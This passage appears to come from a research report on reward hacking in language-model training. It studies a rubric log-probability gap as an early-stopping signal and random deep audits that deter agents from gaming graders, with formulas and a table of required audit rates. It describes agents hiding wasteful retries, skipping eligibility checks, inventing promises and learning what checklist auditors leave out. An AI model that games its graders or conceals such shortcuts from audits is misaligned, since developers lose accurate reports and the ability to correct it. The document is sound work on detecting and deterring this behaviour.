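The result is normally negative because the model wrote the answers when it was given the rubric. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, a gap of −0.3. If later training narrows the gap to −0.1, the model has come closer to writing without the rubric what it would write with it. If the gap stops narrowing or widens again, that suggests further training is no longer teaching the model what the rubric requires.

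In each of four training runs, the gap correlated with the score from the panel of three stronger models at between 0.91 and 0.97. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two measures that climb early and then level off will be highly correlated. The timing of the peaks is more informative. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score, whereas the training grader's score peaked at or very near the end. The gap is therefore an imprecise guide to when the panel's score peaks, but a much better one than the training grader's score.

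Neither signal can detect what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap was still narrowing at the last checkpoint, so a developer relying on it would have kept training. Yet the same panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the untrained model's answers. A held-out grader that applies the same rubric has the same limitation, so at least one of the graders used to decide when to stop training should judge overall quality without a rubric.

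Early stopping offers some protection to unmeasured qualities because it limits how far the model adapts to the score, much like the weaker incentives in the economic models. But if an unmeasured quality starts to deteriorate before the measured ones do, neither signal will show it.

### Random deep audits

Some qualities are measurable but too expensive to check in every run. A developer can check them in a random sample and make the penalty large enough to matter. Suppose hidden waste raises an agent's score by g, the developer audits a share q of runs, and an agent caught wasting resources loses L. The waste costs the agent qL on average, so it stops paying when

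qL > g

If waste adds 0.05 to the score and detection subtracts a full point, the developer has to audit more than 5 percent of runs for the expected penalty to exceed the gain. Auditing one run in ten would cut the cost of grading 100,000 desktop runs with GPT-5.6 Sol from $82,000 to about $8,200.

The required audit rate depends on how much the agent gains. When the agent that retries out of sight goes from three simultaneous attempts to eight, its expected score rises by 0.121, so the developer would have to audit more than 12 percent of runs. The developer could instead scale the penalty to the amount of waste. If the penalty would be 0.1 per attempt with every run metered, a developer who can meter only one run in ten can deduct a full point per attempt in those runs. The average deduction is the same, but individual scores become much noisier.

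Auditors make mistakes, too. If the auditor flags a share d of wasteful runs and a share a of frugal ones, both kinds of run lose points, and only the difference deters waste. The condition becomes

q(d − a)L > g

The difference d − a is Mohammadi's paired discrimination. Using the refund-desk results for graders, and assuming that each fault adds 0.05 to the score and costs one point when flagged, the required rates are:

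| Auditor and fault | d − a | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Step-checking grader, skipped eligibility check | 1.00 | above 5% |
| Step-checking grader, invented promise | 0.18 | above 28% |
| Reply-only grader, skipped eligibility check | 0 | no rate is enough |

An audit discourages skipping only if the auditor can see the process. The reply-only grader cannot, so even if it audited every run, an agent that did the check would be just as likely to lose the point as one that skipped it. Seeing the process requires the same protected logs and meters as full metering.

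The audit result also has to affect the model, through the reward or in some other way. The training algorithm can weaken a penalty even when it is part of the reward. Suppose 8 of 16 attempts at a question are wasteful and score 1.00, while the other 8 score 0.95. If the audit catches none of the wasteful attempts, the algorithm divides the score differences by a tiny standard deviation, which turns the 0.05 advantage into a strong push towards waste. If the audit catches one, the standard deviation becomes much larger, which shrinks the effect of the penalty. Under the training method Yang and colleagues used, the developer would have to audit about 18 percent of runs, instead of the 5 percent the simple rule gives, before the average push turned against waste. The simple rule is more accurate when scores already vary a lot for other reasons, such as failed attempts.

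A larger penalty doesn't solve this problem, because the division cancels most of the increase. It also makes false alarms more harmful. The developer could instead apply audit penalties after the division, or audit whole groups of attempts at once so that wasteful and frugal attempts face the same scrutiny.

Auditors who work from a fixed checklist check only what is on it, and a model could eventually learn what they leave out. An auditor who reads some complete runs without a checklist may notice a problem nobody had thought to look for, just as Kirgis and colleagues found broken airline tasks by reading logs. The developer then has to add a check, meter or rubric criterion for that problem, because noticing it does not change what training rewards.
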